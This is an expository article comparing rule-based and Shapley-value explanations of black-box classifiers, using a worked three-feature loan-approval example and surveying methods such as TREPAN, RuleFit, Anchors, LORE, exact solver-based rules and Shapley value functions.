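# Rule-Based and Shapley-Value Explanations of Black-Box Classifiers

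## What do the two kinds of explanation say about one decision?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier, for example, might take a loan application and return "approve" or "refuse". Developers usually fit such a model to past cases with a machine-learning algorithm, and the result may combine hundreds of small decision trees or millions of numerical weights. Anyone with access to the model can compute its output for a given input, but the computation may be too long for a person to follow.

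Explainable artificial intelligence research tries to make the outputs of black-box classifiers understandable to people. Two of its common tools are decision rules and Shapley values. A decision rule states that if certain conditions on the features hold, the classifier predicts a particular class. A feature is one item of the input, such as an applicant's income. Shapley values divide the classifier's output among the features, giving each feature a number. For the same decision, a rule and a set of Shapley values can even identify different features as important.

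### Black boxes and explanations after training

A black-box classifier is one that people study only through its inputs and outputs, or one too complex to read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that a model is a black box either because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it proprietary. Both causes are common in finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, accounted for 32% of all reported uses of AI. Outside suppliers had provided a third of the systems. Among the firms, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, mainly because of bought-in models, while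 34% reported a complete understanding.

People assessed by these models can have a legal right to an explanation. An Austrian mobile telephone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data Dun & Bradstreet Austria used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet that standard. The Court suggested that telling the customer the extent to which different data would have led to a different result could be appropriate.

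One response is to build a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call this transparency. They distinguish it from explainability, which usually means explaining a model post hoc (after training), sometimes with only the ability to query it. A simple model needs no post hoc explanation because, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, it is its own best explanation. For a complex model, they propose a simpler "explanation model" that approximates the original.

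A surrogate is a simpler model (a tree, a rule set or a linear model) that a developer trains to imitate the black box. It is trained on the black box's outputs, so a good surrogate reproduces the black box's mistakes as well as its correct outputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) therefore distinguishes accuracy, which is how well a model matches the facts, from fidelity, which is how well the surrogate matches the black box. Fidelity here means the share of inputs on which the two give the same output.

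Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as the decision to give an applicant a loan, while a global explanation accounts for the classifier's behaviour as a whole. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, notes that a model too complex to describe in full may still behave simply near one input, and that analysts can aggregate local explanations towards a global view. Explanations based on rules or Shapley values can be local or global. The comparison below is local because the two are easiest to compare on a single decision.

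### A loan classifier with eight possible inputs

Suppose a lender's classifier uses three yes/no features. A is 1 if the applicant has a stable income, B is 1 if the applicant has no past default, and C is 1 if the applicant offers collateral. The classifier approves a loan if A is 1 and at least one of B and C is 1. Its output is A ∧ (B ∨ C), with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. All eight combinations of features are equally likely.

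| A: stable income | B: no past default | C: collateral | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (refuse) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (refuse) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (approve) |
| **1** | **1** | **0** | **1 (approve)** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (approve) |

The row in bold shows the applicant whose decision needs explaining. This applicant has a stable income, no past default and no collateral, and was approved. A reader can check any claim about an explanation against the table's eight rows, which is impossible for a model with fifty features, although showing the full table means this classifier is not really a black box.

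The same classifier can be drawn as a decision tree, a diagram of successive tests. The tree tests A first and refuses if A is 0. If A is 1, it tests B and approves if B is 1. If B is 0, it tests C, approving if C is 1 and refusing if C is 0. The tree's depth, the largest number of tests between the root and a final decision (a "leaf"), is three. For a neural network, depth means the number of layers. As Guidotti and colleagues describe, each path through a tree yields an if-then rule, so this tree gives four rules, two for approval and two for refusal.

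The crude surrogate "approve everyone with a stable income" matches the classifier on seven of the table's eight rows, a fidelity of 87.5%. It is wrong only for the applicant with a stable income, a past default and no collateral. Rudin objects to post hoc explanation in general because of such errors. She argues that a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that a surrogate that was never wrong would make the original model unnecessary. This argument is strong against a surrogate meant to explain the whole model, but weaker against a local rule, which can be exactly true of the inputs it covers without describing the rest of the model.

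### The rule and the numbers

For the approved applicant, a rule-based explanation is *if A and B, approve*. The Shapley values are +5/12 for A, +7/24 for B and −1/12 for C.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Condition in the rule | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stable income | 1 | A = 1 | +5/12 |
| B: no past default | 1 | B = 1 | +7/24 |
| C: collateral | 0 | none | −1/12 |

The rule has no condition on collateral (C), but the applicant's lack of collateral has a small negative Shapley value for approval. Both results are calculated correctly.

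Two rows of the table satisfy the rule's conditions, and the classifier approves both. The rule's coverage, the share of inputs to which it applies, is therefore 1/4. Its precision, the share of those inputs on which its prediction matches the classifier's, is 100%. Dropping the condition on B would double the coverage to 1/2 but lower the precision to 3/4. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) use both measures to choose among local rules. They look for the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach a set precision, which is 95% in their examples. They explained a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. One of their rules predicts a bad loan whenever the applicant's FICO score, a standard American credit score, is at most 649. The rule for a middling applicant also needed the loan amount. It predicts a good loan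 when the score is between 649 and 699 and the loan is between $5,400 and $10,000.

A rule with 100% precision over all possible inputs guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. Its feature values form a minimal sufficient set, a concept from logic, if none can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call such a set a sufficient reason; other researchers call it an abductive explanation. For the loan applicant, A=1 and B=1 form a minimal sufficient set because the classifier might refuse the loan if either value were dropped. Without B=1, the applicant could have a past default and no collateral.

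This applicant has only one minimal sufficient set, but an applicant with all three features in their favour has two, A with B and A with C. Either would justify the approval by itself. Darwiche and Hirth give a similar case from a college-admissions classifier, in which Greg passed the entrance exam, has applied before and has work experience. The exam combined with either of the other facts is enough for admission. A single rule may thus be one of several correct explanations. A feature is irrelevant to a prediction when it belongs to none of the minimal sufficient sets, as C is for the first loan applicant. A feature that is irrelevant to one prediction can still matter to another, since collateral decides the outcome for an applicant with a stable income and a past default.

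Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the credit for a joint result among the players. In machine learning the features take the place of the players. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution to the output over all orders in which the features can be revealed. SHAP, the family of methods and the software that Lundberg and Lee introduced, applies this idea to model predictions. The values trace a path from a base value, the average prediction when none of the features are known, to the actual output. Three of the eight equally likely inputs lead to approval, so the base value here is 3/8. The applicant's output is 1. The three Shapley values account for the difference:

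3/8 + 5/12 + 7/24 − 1/12 = 1

*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) explains for non-specialists that a positive value raises the prediction relative to the reference and a negative value lowers it. C has a negative value because the calculation includes stages at which some features are still hidden. Someone who knew only that the applicant had no collateral would put the chance of approval at 1/4 instead of 3/8. Once A and B are both known, C makes no difference, but the average over orders still includes its effect at earlier stages.

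That average depends on a value function, a rule that assigns the model an output when only some features are known. In the loan case, this is the average output over all inputs that match the known features, with each input equally likely. Real features are rarely independent, and *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* warns that there is then no single correct way to treat the missing ones. The figures above are exact only for the chosen value function and the assumed population of applicants.

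### Selecting features and attributing amounts

The rule and the Shapley values differ on collateral (C) because they explain different things. The rule lists conditions that suffice for this decision, and collateral is not among them. The Shapley values divide the difference between the average output and this output among the features. An unfavourable fact can receive a share of that difference even when the favourable facts are enough to determine the outcome.

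Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, make the same distinction between feature selection, which picks out features whose values explain why the prediction holds, and feature attribution, which assigns each feature a number for its relative importance. Vidal and Ferry organise their survey in much the same way. A rule and a set of Shapley values can therefore differ even when both are computed correctly. The distinction does not settle whether C should receive a share, and Létoffé and colleagues regard non-zero scores for irrelevant features as a defect of SHAP's usual value function.

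Part of the difficulty is that features can interact, meaning that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Among applicants with a stable income, adding collateral turns a refusal into an approval for those with a past default and changes nothing for those without one, so collateral has no single effect. A rule handles this by naming a combination of conditions, without quantifying their effects. A Shapley value averages the different effects into one number.

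### Readability, faithfulness and influence

Comparing the two needs standards that do not favour one question in advance. The first is readability, which is whether people can understand and use an explanation. A common test is simulatability, or how well a person given the explanation can predict the model's behaviour. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) uses two versions: forward simulation, in which participants estimate the model's output for a given input, and counterfactual simulation, in which they change a feature to get a different output.

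The loan rule makes it easy to predict that another applicant with A=1 and B=1 will get a loan. It does not apply to an applicant with a past default, so it does not help predict that decision. The Shapley values +5/12, +7/24 and −1/12 do not show which other applicants they fit. Ribeiro and colleagues call this weakness unclear coverage when they discuss linear explanations, which also give each feature a weight.

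Bin Rawshan and colleagues argue that rules show the thresholds at which a result changes, whereas weights show only which attributes have more influence. They are describing a whole decision tree, which covers refusals as well as approvals. A single sufficient rule carries less information and may not show which changes would reverse the decision. "If A and B, approve" is true of the applicant with all three features, but that applicant would still get the loan with a past default, because the collateral would make up for it.

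Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Fidelity is an incomplete measure of it. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the available data, so a surrogate could match most of the predictions with a rule about race, a feature the model never uses. The surrogate would then have high fidelity but give a false account of the model. Precision has a similar limit, since it measures agreement only where a rule applies. For Shapley values, a correct total doesn't show that the individual shares are right, because infinitely many triples of numbers add up to 5/8.

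The remaining standard, influence, is whether an explanation can show how much a feature matters. The loan rule for this one applicant lists A and B without showing that A matters more. The Shapley values do show this, with 10/24 for A and 7/24 for B. The table supports the difference, since no applicant gets a loan without a stable income, while collateral can make up for a past default.

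## How are decision rules obtained from a black box?

The loan rule *if A and B, approve* came from a table of all eight possible applicants. A realistic model has too many possible inputs for such a table, so researchers instead train a readable model on the black box's outputs, collect rules from the trees inside an ensemble (a model that combines many trees), search for a rule around one input, or prove a rule from a full description of the model. These methods need different degrees of access to the model and offer different levels of assurance that the rule agrees with it. With some, a developer can only measure the agreement afterwards, while others support the rule with a statistical test or a proof.

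### Trees trained on the black box's outputs

The simplest route produces a global surrogate tree. A developer runs the black box on a set of inputs, and a standard tree-growing algorithm fits a tree to the recorded outputs. Each path from the root to a leaf then gives a rule. Vidal and Ferry write the general problem as minimising

L(g, h) + λR(g)

where h is the black box, g is the surrogate, L(g, h) measures how far the two disagree and R(g) measures the surrogate's complexity. A larger λ gives a simpler surrogate, usually at some cost in fidelity.

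The usual tree algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), does not solve this problem exactly. It adds one test at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the mixture of classes in the resulting groups. A common measure of this mixture is the Gini index, which for two classes is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of approvals in a group. The loan classifier approves 3/8 of all inputs, so the index starts at 15/32. Testing A lowers the average index to 6/32, while testing B or C lowers it only to 14/32, so CART tests A first. Among applicants with a stable income, testing B or C then reduces the index equally.

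How the software breaks that tie affects the explanation. If the tree tests B next, the approved applicant's path gives *if A and B, approve*. If it tests C next, the path gives *if A, not C and B, approve*. Both trees reproduce all eight outputs, but the longer rule makes the lack of collateral look like a reason for approval. A path lists every test between the root and the leaf, even those that did not matter for the applicant.

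The classic algorithm of this kind is TREPAN, from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). Craven and Shavlik designed it to describe neural networks, but it uses the network only to label inputs, so it works for other black boxes too. Its main innovation is to generate extra examples as the tree grows. In an ordinary tree, fewer examples reach each new node, so the lower tests can be poor. At each node, TREPAN draws random feature values that satisfy the tests higher up the path, and the network labels the new inputs. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test. However, it draws each feature separately, so some of the generated inputs may combine values that never occur together in real data.

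TREPAN also has a formula for deciding which node to expand next. It picks the one with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's current agreement with the network on those inputs. After the loan tree's first test, the node for applicants without a stable income has a value of 0, because "refuse" is already right for all of them. The node for applicants with a stable income has a value of 1/2 × (1 − 3/4) = 1/8, so TREPAN would expand it. A TREPAN test can also take the form "at least m of these n conditions". The single test "at least one of B and C" completes the loan tree, and its one approval rule, *if A and at least one of B and C, approve*, covers every approved applicant.

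The algorithm turns a node into a leaf once sampling shows, with high probability, that nearly all inputs there belong to one class. It also stops when the tree reaches a size limit, which may leave some leaves mixed. The sampling test applies to single leaves and to generated inputs. Craven and Shavlik measured the fidelity of whole trees on held-out data at about 86% to 96% in four domains.

A global surrogate can also be a set of rules that is not derived from a tree. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents MUSE, which selects rules from a large pool of candidates. Its objective penalises disagreement with the black box, overlap between rules and the number of conditions, and rewards rule sets that cover many inputs. The rules have two levels. Outer conditions divide the population into subgroups, and inner rules describe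 the model's behaviour within each. For example, a lender could request separate rules for applicants with and without a stable income.

Finding the best such rule set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. MUSE uses an approximate search that guarantees at least about one-fifth of the best possible score. Because the score combines fidelity with simplicity and coverage, this does not guarantee any minimum level of fidelity.

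### Rules taken from an ensemble's trees

Random forests and boosted trees already contain rules, because every path in every tree is one. But there may be thousands of these rules, and each contributes only a small part of the final output. RuleFit, SIRUS and inTrees all reduce them to a readable number, but they select and combine the rules differently.

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced RuleFit, which treats each rule as a yes/no variable. Every node except the root supplies a rule, including nodes in the middle of the tree, so a tree with t leaves yields 2(t − 1) rules. The four-leaf loan tree yields six: "A", "not A", "A and B", "A and not B", "A, not B and C", and "A, not B and not C". RuleFit combines all the rules in one equation:

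F(x) = a₀ + Σ aₖrₖ(x) + Σ bⱼlⱼ(xⱼ)

Here rₖ(x) is 1 if input x satisfies rule k and 0 if it does not. The terms lⱼ(xⱼ) are the original features with extreme values trimmed. Friedman and Popescu included them because it can take many rules to approximate a straight-line relationship. RuleFit then chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) + λ(Σ |aₖ| + Σ |bⱼ|)

Fitting minimizes the sum of the prediction error over the training examples and a LASSO penalty, which shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Friedman and Popescu report that 80% to 90% of the terms usually drop out, and the remaining ones form the explanation.

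Without the penalty, two of the six rules are enough to reproduce the loan classifier: "A" with a coefficient of +1, and "A, not B and not C" with a coefficient of −1. The approved applicant satisfies only "A", so the total is 1. A RuleFit rule is one term in a sum and does not determine a decision by itself, so the +1 for "A" does not mean that everyone with a stable income gets a loan.

Friedman and Popescu designed RuleFit to predict real outcomes. To explain a black box with RuleFit, a developer replaces each outcome yᵢ with the black box's output. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of twelve methods, does this for random forests. Its implementation grows new trees on the forest's outputs without inspecting the forest's own trees, so the same procedure would work on a model that a developer can only query.

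SIRUS (Stable and Interpretable Rule Set), which Mairhöfer and colleagues also fitted to a forest's outputs, selects rules by how often they recur. It grows its own forest, in which tests on numerical features may use only a limited set of cut-off points taken from the data's quantiles. Without that restriction, one tree might test for an income above €30,100 and another for an income above €30,250, and the software would count two different rules. SIRUS keeps the rules whose frequency across the trees exceeds a threshold, then removes those that are linear combinations of more frequent ones. Each remaining rule contributes one value when its conditions hold and another when they fail, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these values. SIRUS is designed to be stable, so a developer who repeats the procedure should get much the same rules. However, a rare pattern can disappear from the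 explanation even if the black box uses it.

inTrees works with the original ensemble's own paths. According to *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (2014), it extracts the rules, ranks them, prunes unnecessary conditions from each one and selects a compact set. The pruning step deals with the problem of the longer loan rule. Dropping "not C" from *if A, not C and B, approve* adds no errors, so inTrees can remove it.

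The selected rules form an ordered list. inTrees repeatedly picks the rule with the lowest error, using coverage and length to break ties, and sets aside the inputs that the rule covers. For a new input, the first rule that applies determines the prediction, so each rule has to be read together with the ones before it. One correct list for the loan classifier is "if not A, refuse; otherwise, if B, approve; otherwise, if C, approve; otherwise, refuse". The rule that applies to the approved applicant is *if B, approve*. On its own, this rule would be wrong for half of the applicants it covers, those for whom A is false.

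Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that inTrees calculates each rule's error from the true outcomes, not from the ensemble's outputs. A rule can therefore score well by being right where the ensemble is wrong, which is a problem when the rules are meant to explain the ensemble. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) presents a newer method that selects and shortens rules in a single optimisation, so it can keep a few long rules for interactions while most rules stay short. As with surrogate trees, the only evidence that any of these rule sets matches the ensemble is the fidelity a developer measures.

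### Local rules from perturbed inputs

Anchors finds a rule for a single input by changing that input and observing the output. Let x be the input, f the classifier and r a rule that x satisfies. Let z be a perturbed input, which is a random variation on x. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, give the formal definitions:

precision(r) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies r)

coverage(r) = P(z satisfies r)

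The user sets a precision threshold τ and an allowed risk of error δ, and a rule qualifies only if it reaches precision τ with probability at least 1 − δ. An earlier version of the method, in *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), selected the shortest qualifying rule instead of the one with the largest coverage, on the grounds that shorter rules are easier to read and usually cover more inputs.

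For the loan applicant with A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, the candidate conditions are "A", "B" and "not C". If each perturbed input is equally likely to be any of the eight rows in the table, the calculation is exact.

| Conditions | Inputs covered | Of these, approved | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3/8 |
| A | 4 | 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| not C | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
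| A and B | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| A and not C | 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Anchors starts with no conditions and tries adding each candidate. "A" has the highest precision, but 3/4 is below a 95% threshold, so Anchors keeps "A" and tries adding a second condition. Adding "not C" lowers the precision to 1/2, while adding "B" raises it to 1, so Anchors returns *if A and B, approve*.

With a real model, the software has to estimate precision from samples. Suppose it draws applicants who satisfy "A and B" and the classifier approves every one. If the rule's true precision were below 95%, the chance of 59 approvals in a row would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so 59 samples without a disagreement are enough for a single rule to pass the test with δ = 5%. Anchors has to compare many candidate rules, so it uses the KL-LUCB algorithm to concentrate sampling on those that are hardest to tell apart. Yu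 and colleagues report that a single explanation can still take several hours in some settings. Their method stores unfinished rules from earlier explanations and adapts them to new inputs, which reduced the number of samples by 87% when they explained the language model Llama 3 (8B).

The guarantee holds only for the distribution the perturbed inputs are drawn from. Suppose that in the lender's data 4% of applicants with a stable income have both a past default and no collateral. If Anchors samples from these data, *if A, approve* has a precision of 96% and passes the 95% threshold. It also covers more applicants than *if A and B, approve*, so it would be the preferred rule, even though the classifier refuses some applicants with a stable income.

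Choosing perturbations is even harder for images. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model's classification of a zebra photograph by keeping some patches and replacing the rest with parts of a random image. The model still predicted "zebra" about 95% of the time, even without the animal's head or all four legs. The composites look nothing like real photographs, but the researchers argue that they give more robust explanations than covering patches with grey.

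LORE (Local Rule-Based Explanations), which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018, fits a small decision tree around the input instead of building a single rule. It generates neighbours of the input with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates and keeps the best ones. Some neighbours get the same output as the original input and others get a different one, so the tree has examples from both sides of the boundary. The path that the original input follows through the tree becomes the rule. LORE then looks for paths that lead to the other class and have the fewest conditions that the input fails, and presents these as counterfactual rules.

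If the local tree matches the loan classifier, the applicant's rule is again *if A and B, approve*. The counterfactual rules are *if not A, refuse* and *if A, not B and not C, refuse*. The applicant fails exactly one condition of each, so losing the stable income or having a past default would reverse the decision. An anchor doesn't contain this information, but LORE has no equivalent of the test for τ and δ. Its rules are reliable to the extent that the local tree agrees with the black box on the generated neighbours, which a developer can measure.

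### Rules with a proof

A rule that holds for every sampled input may still have an exception that the sampling missed. Exact methods prove that a rule has no exceptions by reasoning from the model's definition. They need the full definition, including every threshold in every tree, so a bank could not use them on a supplier's model that it can only query.

They prove the guarantee behind a minimal sufficient set. Formally, a set S of features is sufficient for the classifier's output on x if

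for every possible input z: if z agrees with x on all features in S, then f(z) = f(x)

Vidal and Ferry describe a deletion test that finds a minimal sufficient set of features with one check per feature. It starts with all the features, which are sufficient by definition, and tries removing each one in turn. If some input agrees with x on the remaining features but gets a different output, the test puts the feature back; otherwise it leaves the feature out.

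For the approved applicant, the test puts A and B back because the classifier could refuse the loan if either one were missing. It leaves C out, so the sufficient set is A and B. An applicant with all three features in their favour has two minimal sufficient sets, and the test finds A and C if it checks B first, or A and B if it checks C first.

Each check searches all possible inputs for a counterexample. Researchers translate the model into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying the formulas or proves that none exist. For random forests that decide by majority vote, they use solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT). Boosted trees add up numerical scores, so researchers use a related technique, MaxSAT, to find the input on which another class scores highest relative to the predicted class. If the other class does not outscore the predicted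 class on that input, the features in S are sufficient.

The deletion test removes every superfluous feature, but a different sufficient set might contain fewer features. Létoffé and colleagues describe a connection between sufficient sets and contrastive sets that solvers can use to find the smallest sufficient set. A contrastive set is a minimal group of features that can alter the output if their values change. The applicant with all three features in their favour has two contrastive sets, A alone and B with C. Each minimal sufficient set must include at least one feature from every contrastive set and nothing superfluous, so the applicant's minimal sufficient sets are A with B and A with C. Létoffé and colleagues also discuss a version for models whose definition is unavailable. It checks the condition against a sample of the model's behaviour, so its proof holds only for that sample.

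Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, apply exact reasoning to a whole model. They convert a tree ensemble into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every possible input. The method first collects all the thresholds that the ensemble uses for each feature. These divide the space of inputs into cells, and the ensemble's output is constant within each cell. The loan classifier has one threshold per feature and therefore 2³ = 8 cells. The algorithm considers regions, which are rectangular blocks of cells, and calculates the smallest possible depth of a tree for each one:

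- If all the cells in a region have the same class, the depth is 0.
- Otherwise, the depth is the minimum, over all ways of splitting the region in two, of 1 + max(depth of one part, depth of the other part).

The algorithm stores the answer for each region and reuses it, which is called dynamic programming. The loan example has 27 regions. The half with no stable income has depth 0, and the half with a stable income has depth 2 because it still needs tests on B and C. Starting with A gives a depth of 3. Starting with B or C also gives 3, so no equivalent tree is shallower. Every path in the finished tree is a rule with 100% precision. A rule may still contain an unnecessary condition, but the deletion test is easy on a single tree because each check only requires scanning the leaves.

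Computation is the main obstacle. Finding the smallest equivalent tree is NP-hard, and so is checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble. In experiments by Vidal and colleagues on forests of ten trees with a depth of at most three, the running time grew exponentially with the number of features. They also offer a faster version that samples cells to choose each split and creates a leaf only after a solver proves that the whole region belongs to one class. Its trees are still exact but no longer the smallest possible.

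An exact tree can also contain branches for inputs that could never occur, such as a pregnant man. Vidal and colleagues tried removing every split that had training examples on only one side. This made the trees much smaller and barely changed their accuracy, but the trees were no longer guaranteed to be exact, because a new input might fall in a region with no training examples. Vidal and Ferry suggest limiting the proof to plausible inputs instead. The rules can then ignore impossible inputs and remain exact for the rest, provided that the developer has correctly defined which inputs are plausible.

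## How are Shapley values computed for a classifier?

To prove that A and B suffice for approval, a solver only needs to determine whether fixing a given set of features guarantees the output. Shapley values require a number for each set, which is the classifier's expected output when only those features are known. The loan classifier has three features and therefore eight sets, few enough to work through by hand. A classifier with thirty features has more than a billion sets, so software has to estimate the Shapley values or exploit the structure of the model.

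### The formula and its axioms

Let d be the number of features, S a set of features and v(S) the number that the value function assigns to that set. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The bracket contains the marginal contribution of i, which is the change in output when i joins the features in S. The weight w(S) is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all d features arrive in random order. With three features, the weight is 1/3 if S is empty or has two features, and 1/6 if it has one.

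For the approved applicant (A = 1, B = 1, C = 0), v(S) is the approval rate among the rows of the loan table that match the applicant on the features in S. The first six figures below equal the precisions in the Anchors example.

| Known features | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

A lender could learn the three facts in six orders. Each row below shows, for one order, how much each fact changes the expected output when the lender learns it.

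| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +3/8 | +1/4 | 0 |
| A, C, B | +3/8 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| B, A, C | +1/2 | +1/8 | 0 |
| B, C, A | +1/2 | +1/8 | 0 |
| C, A, B | +1/4 | +1/2 | −1/8 |
| C, B, A | +1/2 | +1/4 | −1/8 |
| Average | +5/12 | +7/24 | −1/12 |

Every row adds up to 5/8, the difference between the base value of 3/8 and the output of 1. C contributes nothing when it is added after B, because collateral cannot affect the output once the lender knows there is no past default. In the other three orders, C lowers the expected output. The formula gives the same averages. For A, the calculation is 1/3 × 3/8 + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/12.

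In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved that this is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the model's output and the base value.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same contribution to every set get the same value. B and C do so for the applicant with all three features in their favour, and each gets +1/12.
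- Null player: a feature that never changes v(S) gets zero. C is not a null player for the approved applicant, because it lowers the expected output in three of the six orders.
- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's value is the sum of its values for those two models. Software can therefore explain boosted trees one tree at a time.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, outline why no other division will do. Any value function is a sum of simple bonuses, each of which takes effect only when a particular group of features is known. Efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom force an equal split of each bonus within its group, and additivity then fixes the totals. In the loan example, C takes part in four bonuses: −1/8 by itself, −1/8 with A, +1/8 with B, and +1/8 with A and B together. Its value is

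−1/8 − 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/24 = −1/12

A Shapley value combines a feature's own effect and its shares of interactions with other features into a single number, as Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*.

The result is unique only under all four axioms. The Banzhaf value, an alternative from the study of voting, weights every set equally and does not satisfy the efficiency axiom. For the approved applicant, the Banzhaf values are 13/32 for A, 9/32 for B and −3/32 for C, which total 19/32 instead of the 20/32 that efficiency requires. Some evidence suggests that people divide credit as Shapley's axioms require. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues asked 33 people to divide a "sickness score" among fever, cough and headache. The consensus answers matched the Shapley values in all twelve cases,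 although the models were tiny trees that used only two of the symptoms.

### Filling in the missing features

The axioms apply to any value function and do not determine which one to use. A classifier normally needs a complete input, so v(S) requires some way to fill in the features outside S. The loan example avoids the difficulty because its features are independent. When features are correlated, the two main choices give different answers:

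conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here E is an average, x is the applicant and X is a random input. The conditional version averages the output over people who match the applicant on S, so the features outside S take values typical of such people. The interventional version keeps the applicant's values for S and copies the rest from a background sample of other applicants, even if the combination is implausible.

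Suppose a bank's classifier approves every applicant with a stable income and nobody else. The bank also records home ownership, which the classifier does not use. Half the applicants have a stable income, half own a home, and 90% have both or neither. The calculation below is for an approved homeowner.

| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(stable income) | 1 | 1 |
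| v(home ownership) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of stable income | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Shapley value of home ownership | +0.2 | 0 |

Home ownership gets credit under conditional Shapley values because it is evidence of a stable income. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar two-feature case to argue that conditional values can mislead. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. It calls interventional values "true to the model" because they give credit only to features the model uses, and conditional values "true to the data" because they also reflect correlations between features.

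Chen and colleagues tested interventional and conditional Shapley values, each on a task that suited it. They trained a linear model to predict default on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten features with their population averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the interventional value of a feature in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the amount the replacement removes. In the other experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit across each group.

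The interventional version better suits a refused applicant, who wants to know what the bank's classifier did. Conditional values can help an auditor who suspects that a model uses permitted features as stand-ins for a protected one, but they depend on which features the auditor includes. Leaving home ownership out of the example above raises the conditional value of stable income from 0.3 to 0.5, even though the classifier is unchanged. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, prove a similar result for an exact copy of a feature and warn that two fairness audits of one model could therefore produce different figures.

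Interventional values have a different weakness. They depend on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. Replacing only the third creates an input that breaks this relationship. Nothing like it appeared in the training data, yet the model's output for it still counts towards the explanation.

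Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, but the usual calculation is interventional. It follows from their assumption that features are independent, which makes the expectations easier to estimate. Létoffé and colleagues reject the expected output and base their corrected SHAP scores on sufficient sets instead.

### The path-dependent version for trees

Tree models allow a third value function, which needs no background data. The software goes down the tree, following the applicant's branch at each test on a known feature. If the feature is unknown, it takes both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, describe this path-dependent version as the most widely used in practice because it is fast.

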